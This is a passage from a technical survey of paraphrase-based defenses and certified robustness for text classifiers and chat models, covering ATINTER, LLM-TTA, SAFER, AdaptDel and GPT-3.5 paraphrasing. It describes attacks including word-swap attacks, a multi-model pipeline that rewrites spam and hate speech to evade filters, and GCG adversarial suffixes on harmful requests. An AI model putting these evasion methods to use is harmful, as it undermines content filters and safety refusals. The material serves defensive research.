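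*ExplainableGuard* (2025) has a language model explain each edit it makes as it cleans a text, so that a person can check its reasons. In one case, it changed "gurl" back to "girl", explaining that the misspelling was deliberate. In another, it identified "hate" as a substitution meant to flip the sentiment. The explanations are useful because reviewers sometimes do mean "hate", and the model could mistake their own word for an attack.

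### Trained and general rewriters compared

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues compared ATINTER with their three-way GPT-4o vote. They also used GPT-4o's rewordings of 10,000 sentences to train three copies of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to paraphrase, summarize and back-translate locally.

| Text | No defense | ATINTER | GPT-4o vote | GPT-2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, clean | 91.7% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.8% |
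| Movie reviews, TextFooler | 4.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Movie reviews, DeepWordBug | 15.5% | 26.4% | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| News, clean | 94.6% | 93.9% | 92.4% | 88.8% |
| News, TextFooler | 17.3% | 74.4% | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| News, DeepWordBug | 32.9% | 43.7% | 87.4% | 78.3% |

The classifier was BERT for the reviews and RoBERTa for the news. Each GPT-4o rewriter also beat ATINTER on its own. Summarizing did best on attacked text, though it sometimes reduced accuracy more on clean text. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 277 texts, so the vote's apparent improvement on clean movie reviews, from 91.7% to 92.1%, corresponds to one review.

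Some of the advantage probably comes from the prompt, which asked GPT-4o not only to paraphrase but also to remove distinctive style, rhetorical flourishes and complicated syntax and to write in a neutral tone. That pushes every text toward standard English, whereas ATINTER changes only what it recognizes as an edit. Gupta and colleagues' own results suggest that a larger model also helps, but size can't be the whole explanation, because three small GPT-2 models reach 74%. Those models lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points, a loss that ATINTER mostly avoids.

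The comparison may also have been uneven. The GPT-4o vote faced only transfer attacks, an easy test because the adversarial texts are made in advance. ATINTER's scores are very close to the ones Gupta and colleagues got when the attacks could query the whole system: 24.2% against 24.0% for TextFooler on movie reviews, and 26.4% against 25.3% for DeepWordBug. One would expect ATINTER to do noticeably better against transfer attacks. Either it gains little from the easier test, or Jiang and colleagues ran the attacks directly against ATINTER but not against their own rewriters. A fair comparison would let TextFooler query the GPT-4o system too.

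### Adversarial texts written by language models

The attacks so far swap words or letters, which leaves awkward text that a rewriter can repair. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models write the adversarial text. They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, which they prompted to flag spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In the stronger of their two attacks, one model explains why the target flagged a message, a second turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still similar. The steps repeat for up to eight rounds and require only the target's label.

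As a defense, Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each successful adversarial text before it reached the target. At first, they used a paraphrasing prompt from earlier research, and GPT-4o kept replying with a sentence about having training data up to October 2023. If nobody had read the outputs, the experiment would have tested the filters on that harmless sentence instead of on paraphrases. The researchers wrote a new prompt that put the instruction in the system message and the text in the user's message, and GPT-4o then paraphrased properly.

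For the stronger attack on GPT-4o, the results were:

| Task | Attack success rate | Successful attacks caught after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 21.6% |
| Second spam dataset | 47.4% | 25.2% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 10.0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 2.2% |

Across both attacks and both targets, paraphrasing caught between 0% and 40% of the texts. This too was a transfer test, in which no attacker adapted to the paraphraser, yet the defense had performed better under the same condition elsewhere. A fluent message has no odd synonyms for the paraphraser to replace with more common words. Sultana and colleagues also note that chat models trained to avoid offensive language tend to soften hateful text when they paraphrase it, which makes it less like the text the filter is meant to detect.

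Some of these failures may not be the defense's fault, because the attack had already softened the text. In one example, the attack replaced the insult in a tweet rating a woman out of ten with "this person". In another, it changed a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee into a claim that he had supported it. A filter may well be right to pass the new tweet, in which case no paraphrase could or should restore the old label. Sultana and colleagues noticed this in their inspection, and also found spam in which a placeholder had replaced the link or phone number. They don't say how many of the successes were of this kind.

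A rewriter that targets a particular style of attack can do better. Bethany and colleagues studied the rewordings that had fooled their fact-checkers, found that many relied on complicated sentences and hedging, and rewrote incoming claims to remove those patterns. This cut the attack's success rate by up to 65%, though an attacker who learned of the defense could look for a different style.

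## Averaging a classifier's predictions over several paraphrases

Masking and refilling a review worked much better with ten copies than with one. A defender can likewise average a classifier's predictions over several whole paraphrases. Researchers call this test-time augmentation when the aim is better accuracy on ordinary inputs. The technique comes from image recognition, where a program might classify a photograph together with flipped and cropped copies of it.

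Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, tested averaging on a model that labels online comments as toxic or not. They made copies of each comment, changed one random word in each copy, for example by replacing it with a synonym, and averaged the model's scores for the original and the copies. Accuracy was 92.3% without averaging, and adding one copy made no significant difference. Four copies raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, and sixteen copies, made with four kinds of edit, raised it by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

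Averaging worked even though a single edit, on average, broke more correct predictions than it fixed. Lu and colleagues found that the copies agreed more often on corrected mistakes (0.51 on their measure of overlap) than on new ones (0.23), so averaging kept many of the corrections while the other copies outvoted most of the new mistakes.

### Paraphrases from a language model

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, replaced the word edits with whole paraphrases and called the method LLM-TTA. Stable Beluga 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, writes four new versions of the input, and an unchanged classifier labels those four and the original. The system averages the five sets of probabilities when the classifier is BERT, and takes a vote when it is one of two larger models, T5 or Falcon.

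They compared two prompts. The first asks for a paraphrase. The second, which they call in-context rewriting, shows the rewriter 16 unlabeled texts from the classifier's training data and asks it to reword the input as if it were one of them. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews might do better on a film critic's sentence if the sentence reads like an Amazon review.

For each of three tasks, O'Brien and colleagues trained BERT on text from one source, then tested it on that source and on text from elsewhere. They trained the sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews and also tested it on tweets, film reviews and a set of deliberately difficult sentences. They trained the toxicity classifier on comments from news sites and also tested it on three other collections. For news topics, the unfamiliar texts were the same articles rewritten by GPT-3.5 as social media posts.

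| Text | No rewriting | Word substitutions | German round trip | Plain paraphrases | Guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, unfamiliar | 52.1% | 51.4% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| Toxicity, unfamiliar | 53.9% | 52.7% | 62.1% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| News topics, unfamiliar | 88.6% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Sentiment, familiar | 90.4% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Toxicity, familiar | 88.5% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
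| News topics, familiar | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 93.5% |

Both kinds of paraphrase helped on unfamiliar text and did little harm on familiar text, although T5 lost almost 3 points on familiar news. Word substitutions lowered accuracy on two of the three unfamiliar tasks, possibly because this test altered up to ten words per text, while Lu and colleagues altered one.

O'Brien and colleagues call guided rewriting the best method overall, but plain paraphrasing had a higher average gain for BERT on unfamiliar text (4.8 points, compared with 4.5) because it did so well on toxicity. Guided rewriting also raised the similarity of film reviews to Amazon reviews only from 0.33 to 0.34, on a scale where identical text scores 1.

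The gains were modest. Even with guided rewriting, BERT mislabeled 43% of the unfamiliar sentiment texts. Falcon, a language model that classifies by following a prompt, became less accurate on unfamiliar sentiment and toxicity texts. When Stable Beluga classified the unfamiliar toxicity texts itself, it scored 71.8%, higher than BERT did with Stable Beluga's rewrites. A defender who already runs a capable rewriter could test whether it can replace the classifier.

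Writing four paraphrases of every input is expensive. Most of the benefit came from the first two, and O'Brien and colleagues saved more by rewriting only the inputs BERT was unsure about. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x),

which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one label. The system rewrites a text only if H(x) exceeds a threshold chosen on familiar, labeled data. With guided rewriting, this kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained on unfamiliar sentiment while rewriting 57% of the texts. On toxicity, it kept 4.5 of 7.2 points while rewriting two-thirds. On news, it rewrote only 4% of the texts and kept about half of a small gain.

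### What a vote can add

Suppose a classifier with two labels gets each of five paraphrases right with probability 0.7, and its mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 21 paraphrases, the figure is 0.97. But if each paraphrase is right with probability 0.4, a majority of five is right with probability only 0.32, and that probability falls toward zero as paraphrases are added. When there are more than two labels, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that a vote over enough independent samples almost surely fails if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

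Paraphrases of the same text are not independent, however, because they share a source, a rewriter and a classifier. If the rewriter misses a reviewer's sarcasm once, it will probably miss it again. A classifier that has learned to treat some phrase as praise will do so in every version that keeps the phrase.

Suppose half of all reviews are easy, and the classifier labels each paraphrase of them correctly 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it labels each paraphrase of those correctly 50% of the time. The average accuracy on a single paraphrase is still 70%, but a majority vote over five now gets 99% of the easy reviews right and only 50% of the hard ones, or 75% overall instead of 84%. More paraphrases would barely help, because accuracy is already almost perfect on the easy reviews and stays at 50% on the hard ones.

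The usual way to express this is through ρ, the correlation between any two votes being correct. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among n:

Var = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of n independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so n correlated votes reduce variance only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated attempts at math problems. In the example with easy and hard reviews, ρ is 0.19, so five paraphrases count as 2.8 independent ones, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, or about 5. This would explain why LLM-TTA gained so little after the second paraphrase. The rewriter also ran at a low randomness setting on the unfamiliar texts, which probably made its paraphrases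 more alike.

Studies have measured high correlations between language models' answers. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as checking a claim against evidence. When one model answered the same question several times, its votes were almost identical, and a majority of three was barely better than a single vote. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports the same pattern for a Claude model that stood in for individual voters. For more than 99% of the voters, the model cast the same vote in all five runs, and five runs were no more accurate than one.

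Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Li and Hai calculate that if each voter is right 80% of the time, the correlations typical of open models from different families would leave the vote with between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error rate, however many models voted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

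### Paraphrasing a question or repeating it

Rewording the input might make the errors less alike than repeating the same question would. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small chat model from 2025, on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks covering academic subjects, mathematics, images and the sentiment of movie reviews. The model answered each question several times, and the researchers used the majority answer. In one condition the question stayed the same, in another each answer came from a different paraphrase, and in a third the researchers added typos.

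| Source of variety | Average gain over a single answer | Questions on which the answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | 0.9 points | 22.8% |
| Paraphrasing it | 1.8 points | 27.4% |
| Adding typos | 1.2 points | 37.8% |

Paraphrasing raised accuracy twice as much as repetition did, and did better on five of the six benchmarks. The disagreement rates come from runs where both methods used the same number of answers. For the accuracy gains, each method used two, four or six answers, whichever had worked best on separate questions. The average was 4.3 answers for paraphrasing and 4.7 for repetition. Paraphrasing also needed one extra call to write the paraphrases.

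Typos produced the most disagreement but a smaller gain than paraphrases. The answers differed more partly because more of them were wrong, so typos lowered both ρ and p. A useful rewording has to change the classifier's mistakes without causing too many new ones. Nitarach found the same tradeoff when varying instructions instead of paraphrases. With one prompt and eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems, an open model averaged 39.3 correct answers. Spreading the attempts over four problem-solving strategies gave 38 to 40, and each new strategy averaged less than the original when used alone.

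The advantage of paraphrasing is statistically significant but small, about 21 questions out of 2,400. In a longer test on mathematics, repetition did almost as well once the model had ten tries. The gain also shrank with stronger models. On a multilingual exam, paraphrasing added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest of the three. Today's leading models are stronger still, so paraphrasing may add little on questions like these. Counting votes also requires answers that can match exactly, which a chatbot's free-form replies rarely do.

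### Unfamiliar text and deliberate attacks

None of these experiments included an attacker working against the paraphraser. O'Brien and colleagues studied natural shifts, in which a classifier trained on one kind of writing is tested on another. Two of their seven unfamiliar datasets do contain adversarial text, both from the benchmark in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Yuan and colleagues made the first, AdvCivil, by adding typos and distracting sentences to online comments. The second, DynaSent, includes sentences that people wrote to fool a sentiment model. These texts are fixed and were aimed at other models, so they are an even easier test than a transfer attack on BERT itself.

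On AdvCivil, BERT's accuracy was about 63% with plain paraphrases and 52% with guided rewriting. The two methods were within a point of each other on the other toxicity datasets, so nearly all of plain paraphrasing's lead in toxicity detection comes from AdvCivil. O'Brien and colleagues don't report BERT's accuracy on AdvCivil without rewriting, so we can't tell from these scores how much either method helped. Both scores are also well below the 82% that a filter would get by flagging every comment, since 82% of the comments are toxic.

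The guided prompt may have done worse because it lets the rewriter change details, which could remove the insult along with the typos. On all three toxicity datasets, guided rewriting helped only with non-toxic comments. That is worrying for a content filter, because attackers want toxic comments to be labeled harmless. A rewriter that softens text would help them, and Sultana and colleagues noticed this softening when chat models paraphrased hateful text.

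Many errors on unfamiliar text are accidents of wording, so most paraphrases may avoid them. An attacker searches for errors on purpose, but the arithmetic of voting is the same. A vote will restore the right label more reliably than one paraphrase could if the attack fails in most paraphrases, but it will make the wrong label more likely if the rewriter usually preserves the attack.

LLM-TTA would help an attacker by including the original text in the average, which a paraphrase defense normally discards, and by averaging probabilities instead of taking a vote. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives an attacked review the wrong label with 99% confidence, and gives each of its four paraphrases the right label with 60% confidence. The average probability of the right label is (0.01 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.48, so the system still chooses the wrong label, even though it classified four of the five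 versions correctly. A vote, or an average over the paraphrases alone, would have produced the right label.

The other weakness is that inputs the classifier labels confidently skip the rewriter, so the defense does nothing against an attack that makes the classifier confidently wrong. TextFooler usually stops as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the classifier unsure. But an attacker who knew about the threshold could keep editing until the prediction's entropy fell below it.

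Averaging may even make it easier for an attacker who can query the whole system to search for adversarial edits. The score from a single random paraphrase varies between queries, which hides the effect of a small edit. An average over many paraphrases varies less, so the attacker can see more clearly which edits are working. There is also no proof that such a search must fail against LLM-TTA.

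## What can be proved about a classifier smoothed over rewordings

A system can reword a text without paraphrasing it, by replacing each word with a random choice from a fixed list. For this kind of rewording, researchers can sometimes prove that no attacker who swaps synonyms will change the system's answer on a given text. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers every combination of swaps in a stated set, so it holds however the attacker searches and whatever they know about the defense. Testing the combinations one by one would be impractical, because a review in which 20 words have five synonyms each has 6²⁰ possible versions, or more than three quadrillion.

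### How SAFER's proof works

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives a proof that works for any classifier, even one the defender can only query. Each word has a synonym list, which the attacker may use to swap words at every position in the text, and a replacement list, which the defender draws from. Both lists come from GloVe, a table of word vectors in which related words lie close together. A word's synonyms are those whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its own. Its replacement list contains the 100 closest words that can be reached through chains of synonyms.

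The system makes thousands of copies of each input text and replaces every word in each copy with a random choice from that word's replacement list. It then returns the label that the classifier gives most often to these copies.

Suppose a review reads "decent film", and an attacker may change it to "good movie". The replacement lists of "decent" and "good" have 90 of their 100 words in common, and those of "film" and "movie" have 95. "Decent film" has 100 × 100 = 10,000 equally likely random versions, of which 90 × 95 = 8,550 are also versions of "good movie". The attack can therefore affect at most 14.5% of the versions. If the classifier labeled 85% of the versions positive before the attack, it still labels at least 70.5% positive afterward, so the answer is still positive.

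For a longer text, let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's replacement list that also appears in the list of one of its synonyms. An attacker who can swap all L words can't change the probability of any label by more than

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L.

The attack might lower the leading label's probability by q and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so a certificate requires a gap of more than 2q between them. In the example, the gap is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, which exceeds 2q = 0.29. Ye and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone can't support a weaker requirement, because for some classifier with the same probabilities, the gap would shrink by the full 2q.

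The system doesn't know the exact probabilities and has to estimate them from n random copies. To allow for sampling error, Ye and colleagues require the estimated gap to exceed 2q by a further

2√[(ln(1/δ) + ln k)/(2n)],

where k is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance of issuing a false certificate. With 5,000 copies, two labels and δ = 0.01, this adds 0.046, so "decent film" now needs a gap of 0.336 and still gets its certificate. With only four copies, the number of paraphrases LLM-TTA used, it would add 1.63. Since no gap can be larger than 1, four paraphrases could never support a certificate of this kind.

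### How many reviews it certifies

The bound weakens quickly as texts get longer. If every word has an overlap of 95% and the classifier's votes split 85 to 15, the certificate fails for texts longer than eight words. Even with a unanimous vote, the limit is 13 words. A 200-word review needs an average overlap of at least 99.6%.

SAFER can reach this because of how it builds the replacement lists. If chains of synonyms connect fewer than 100 words, those words all get the same list, so swapping one for another has no effect on the random copies. Only words from larger groups add to q.

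Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the system both classifies correctly and certifies. On IMDB film reviews, SAFER reached 81.2% with a small convolutional network and 87.4% with BERT. On Amazon reviews, with five possible labels, it reached only 24.9%. The best earlier method, which traces the range of values through the network layer by layer, reached 79.7% on IMDB and 14.0% on Amazon, and doesn't work with BERT. Certificates are probably harder to get with more labels because the classifier splits its votes between neighboring ratings, which narrows the gap between the top two.

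Undefended BERT was 91% accurate on IMDB, and TextFooler cut that to 20.1%. With SAFER, accuracy can't fall below about 87% under any attack that stays within the synonym lists. The guarantee doesn't cover words outside those lists, which may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues measured only 8.7% accuracy for SAFER under TextFooler on short film-review excerpts.

The length of the replacement lists controls a tradeoff, which Ye and colleagues measured with the convolutional network on IMDB:

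| Maximum length of replacement list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Longer lists overlap more, so the system can certify nearly every review it gets right. But they also contain words further from the original, so the classifier gets fewer reviews right. To limit this loss of accuracy, Ye and colleagues trained the classifier on randomly substituted text, so a defender who wants these results also has to do some training.

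### What a paraphraser would need

The same argument applies to any random rewriter T. Let g_c(x) be the probability that f gives label c to a random rewording of x. If an attacker changes x to x′, the rewriter produces some texts more often than before and others less often. The total variation distance d between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts:

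d(x, x′) = max over sets S of |P(T(x) ∈ S) − P(T(x′) ∈ S)|.

One such set contains all the texts that f labels c. The probability of landing in it is g_c, so

|g_c(x′) − g_c(x)| ≤ d(x, x′).

If A is the leading label and B any other, the gap between them after the attack is at least

g_A(x) − g_B(x) − 2d(x, x′).

Label A therefore remains the most probable label if the original gap exceeds 2d. With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the distance d must be below 0.35 for every x′ the certificate is meant to cover.

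In SAFER, q is the largest value that d can take. It is easy to compute because the lists are known, every word on a list is equally likely, and the system draws each replacement independently. d is largest when the attacker replaces each word with the synonym whose list overlaps least with the original word's list, so the defender can find the worst text without searching every combination.

A neural paraphraser has no such lists. A defender who runs the model and can read its output probabilities could still estimate d for one particular pair of texts. They would generate paraphrases of x and check how likely the model was to write each of them from x′ instead:

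d(x, x′) = average over z from T(x) of max(0, 1 − P(T(x′) = z)/P(T(x) = z)).

A certificate has to cover every x′ with the same meaning as x. Nobody can list all those texts, and a small change in the input can cause a large change in a neural network's output. Although d can never exceed 1, no known method gives a useful upper limit on it over the whole set.

For many ordinary pairs, the distance is probably too large anyway. Suppose an attacker adds an odd word to a review, and the paraphraser repeats it in 40% of its outputs but never writes it when given the original review. The probability that a paraphrase contains the word has risen from 0 to 0.4, so d is at least 0.4 and the 85–15 certificate fails. It fails even if the word doesn't affect the classifier's output, because the argument uses only the vote shares of f.

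Making the paraphraser more random would increase the overlap between its outputs, as longer replacement lists do in SAFER, but it would also make the paraphrases less faithful.

If a rewriter turned every version of a message into the same text, then T(x) would equal T(x′) and d would be zero, so f would give the same answer to every version even if f itself were fragile. The system wouldn't need thousands of copies or a vote. Gupta and colleagues trained ATINTER toward this goal, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed on a new text.

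Deciding which texts such a rewriter should merge is also hard. "Excellent" is close to "good", "good" to "decent", and "decent" to "passable". If the rewriter merges every pair of neighbors, it also merges "excellent" with "passable" and loses a difference that matters in a review. If it keeps any two neighbors separate, an attacker can change the output by swapping those near-synonyms.

### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

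Later certificates cover more kinds of edit. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers four, using a different kind of random noise for each. For synonyms, it chooses closer words more often, whereas SAFER chooses all the words on a list equally often. For reordering, it shuffles the words. For insertions, it shuffles the words and adds noise to the vectors that represent them inside the classifier. For deletions, it shuffles the words and blanks some out.

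The table gives their certified accuracy with BERT at the best of three noise levels. It also includes their own test of SAFER.

| Data | Clean accuracy, no smoothing | SAFER, synonyms | Text-CRS, synonyms | Text-CRS, reordering | Text-CRS, insertion | Text-CRS, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
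| IMDB | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

SAFER does far better on Amazon here than the 24.9% that Ye and colleagues reported, mainly because these reviews have two labels instead of five. Some certified figures are higher than ordinary clean accuracy, which is possible because they come from differently trained classifiers and samples of 500 texts. The scores also include certificates no matter how little change they cover. As Zhang and colleagues required certificates to cover more change, accuracy fell, eventually to zero.

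These certificates can cover very little. A deletion certificate with a radius of 2 covers the removal of two words. An insertion certificate depends on the distance between word vectors. With BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbors, but only 11% of those drawn from its fifty nearest.

To defend against reordering, the system shuffles the whole text at the highest noise level. Two texts with the same words in a different order then have the same random versions, so d is zero and no reordering can change the answer. BERT still scored 91.8% on IMDB and 94.4% on AG News. Accuracy stays high because the topic of an article or the verdict of a review depends mostly on which words appear. A classifier behind the same defense could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and a chatbot would receive its users' questions with the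 words scrambled.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) provides one certificate that covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to r edits in total. The system classifies many copies of the text, each with most of the words deleted at random. Suppose it deletes each word with probability 0.9, and an attacker substitutes one word. The substituted word is deleted in 90% of the copies, so d is at most 0.1. For r substitutions, d is at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. With an 85–15 split, this certifies four substitutions, since 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344.

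A long text can lose a larger share of its words before it becomes unreadable, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length. In their main IMDB test, the classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on such fragments, saw about 23 words of any review of average length or more. They plot certified accuracy against the size of the certified set and also report the average number of edits certified, counting a misclassified text as zero:

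| Data | Clean accuracy, no smoothing | Clean accuracy, AdaptDel | Average edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |
| Spam email | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |

A version that tuned the deletion rate for each range of text lengths certified an average of 12.35 edits on spam, with clean accuracy of 96.9%. Deleting more words generally certified more edits but reduced accuracy. On Yelp, a minimum deletion rate of 95% raised the average to 1.41 edits but lowered clean accuracy to 48.4%.

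For at least half of the IMDB reviews, the certificate covers more than 10¹⁴ other texts. Most are nonsense, because the attacker may insert any word anywhere. The certificate usually doesn't cover a natural paraphrase that changes ten words. Some covered texts should get a different label. A certificate for even one edit guarantees that deleting "not" won't change the label, which is reasonable for a long review with many other clues but wrong for "not a good film". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

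They also ran ordinary attacks on 200 IMDB reviews, and TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5%. This is consistent with the certificates, because TextFooler can change far more than three words. It would change about 30 words in an average IMDB review at the rate Jin and colleagues found on Yelp.

### A certificate for a chat model

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to GPT-3.5. A language model first ranks the input's words by importance and removes the least important. The system then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text with random synonym substitutions and groups them by similarity of meaning. It keeps only the largest group and takes a majority vote among GPT-3.5's answers to those copies.

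The certificate gives the number of words an attacker could replace without changing the majority. Wang and colleagues certified an average of 1.58 replaced words on the movie-review excerpts of SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

These guarantees are weaker than SAFER's. Their bound is the usual distance multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which is meant to reflect how rarely a substitution changes the model's answer. A smaller γ gives a larger certificate. Wang and colleagues approximate the worst case for γ from the model's vote share instead of computing it. The approximation assumes that two events are independent, and if they aren't, the certificate may be false.

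The proof also treats each replaced word as hidden, so its replacement can't depend on what the attacker wrote. But the method uses WordNet, a synonym dictionary, and appears to look up synonyms of the word it is replacing. If so, an attacker's swap would also change which replacements are available. SAFER measures this effect by how much the two words' lists of synonyms overlap.

The text is shortened before smoothing, so the certificate covers changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original. One changed word could alter the importance ranking and lead the language model to keep different words. The shortening step is itself a neural rewriter, and nobody has shown how much its output can change when its input changes. The same problem prevents a certificate for a paraphraser.

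### Whole-sentence paraphrases

No published certificate appears to cover every paraphrase of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues certify against word-level edits and suggest that their theorems could extend to sentence-level attacks, but they don't carry out the extension. Newer work still focuses on word-level changes. For example, *S-GBT* (2026) certifies against word substitution.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies what it calls paraphrase stability, but only for a finite list of edits chosen in advance. The certificate covers whether two texts count as similar when a model turns them into vectors. The list of harmless edits can include synonyms, typos and changes between active and passive voice. A separate list contains edits that change the meaning, such as adding a negation or swapping a name, and the method checks whether these move the vector further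 than the harmless ones do. This avoids AdaptDel's problem with "not". However, the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases missing from the list, and adding more edits can only weaken the result.

Another approach is to test a sample of paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which score whether a chatbot's replies are safe. A language model rewrites each reply in several ways, another model removes rewrites that changed the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the safety scores vary. They then train the guard to score all versions alike. This can make the guard more consistent, but it doesn't prove that any particular paraphrase outside the sample would get the same score. Even if 1,000 random paraphrases all kept the same label, a defender could only be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of that rewriter's paraphrases would change it. An attacker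 would look for one of those, or write a paraphrase that the rewriter would never produce.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, come closer to a proof about whole sentences. In one example, a chatbot must admit it isn't human whenever a user asks. Users can ask in countless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?" The method takes one such question, generates several rewordings, and converts them all into vectors. It then draws a box around the vectors, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point inside the same label. Unlike a list of edits, the box contains infinitely many points, so the proof can cover rewordings that nobody has written yet.

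It is hard to know which sentences the box contains. Most points in it don't correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. A larger box contains more rewordings but is harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built around actual rewordings contained more rewordings and were easier to verify than regions of a fixed shape around a single sentence, especially when they also trained the classifier on attacks within those boxes.

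The box can also contain sentences that mean something else. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chat model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the vector for that sentence falls inside the box, the proof still holds, but it guarantees that the classifier will misclassify the sentence.

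## ChatGPT as a paraphraser against adversarial suffixes

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot's paraphrases will stop an attack, so the evidence for this defense is experimental. Jain and colleagues ran the first such experiment on chat models in 2023. They had GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, paraphrase every prompt before it reached an open model with 7 billion parameters. A one-line instruction told GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the sentences that followed, and its output was limited to 100 tokens.

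Jain and colleagues ran the GCG attack for 500 steps to produce 20-token suffixes, which they added to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They searched for the suffixes using two of the protected models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and also tried them on Alpaca. The search did not include the paraphraser, so the experiment tested whether suffixes found without the defense would transfer to models that had it.

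| Model | Success with the request alone | With a suffix | With a suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. In one example, GPT-3.5 paraphrased a request for a plan to hack into a network as a request for a strategy to breach one, and left out the suffix. The request was as harmful as before, but Vicuna now refused it.

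Paraphrasing never turned a failed attack on Vicuna into a successful one. Jain and colleagues write that successes fell from 74 to 5, but the 79% success rate suggests that 79 of 100 attacks worked at first and paraphrasing stopped 74 of them.

### Why Alpaca kept answering

Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests without a suffix, so removing the suffix left a request that it would usually still answer. A perfect paraphraser would remove the suffix and reword the request, and the model should then reply about as it would to the request alone. Paraphrasing can therefore restore a refusal only when the model would have refused the request without the suffix.

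Paraphrasing removed 63 of the 65 percentage points that the suffix had added to Guanaco's attack success rate, though the resulting 33% is higher than Vicuna's 5%. Most of the remaining successes occur because Guanaco answers some harmful requests even without a suffix, which its developers would have to fix by training it differently. A success rate after paraphrasing is hard to interpret without the rate for plain requests.

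All these rates are approximate because Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". Under this rule, a confused reply counts as a success if it doesn't apologize, and a harmful reply counts as a failure if it warns about the law. Such errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 79% to 5%, but they could easily account for a difference of a few percentage points.

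### When the paraphraser refuses

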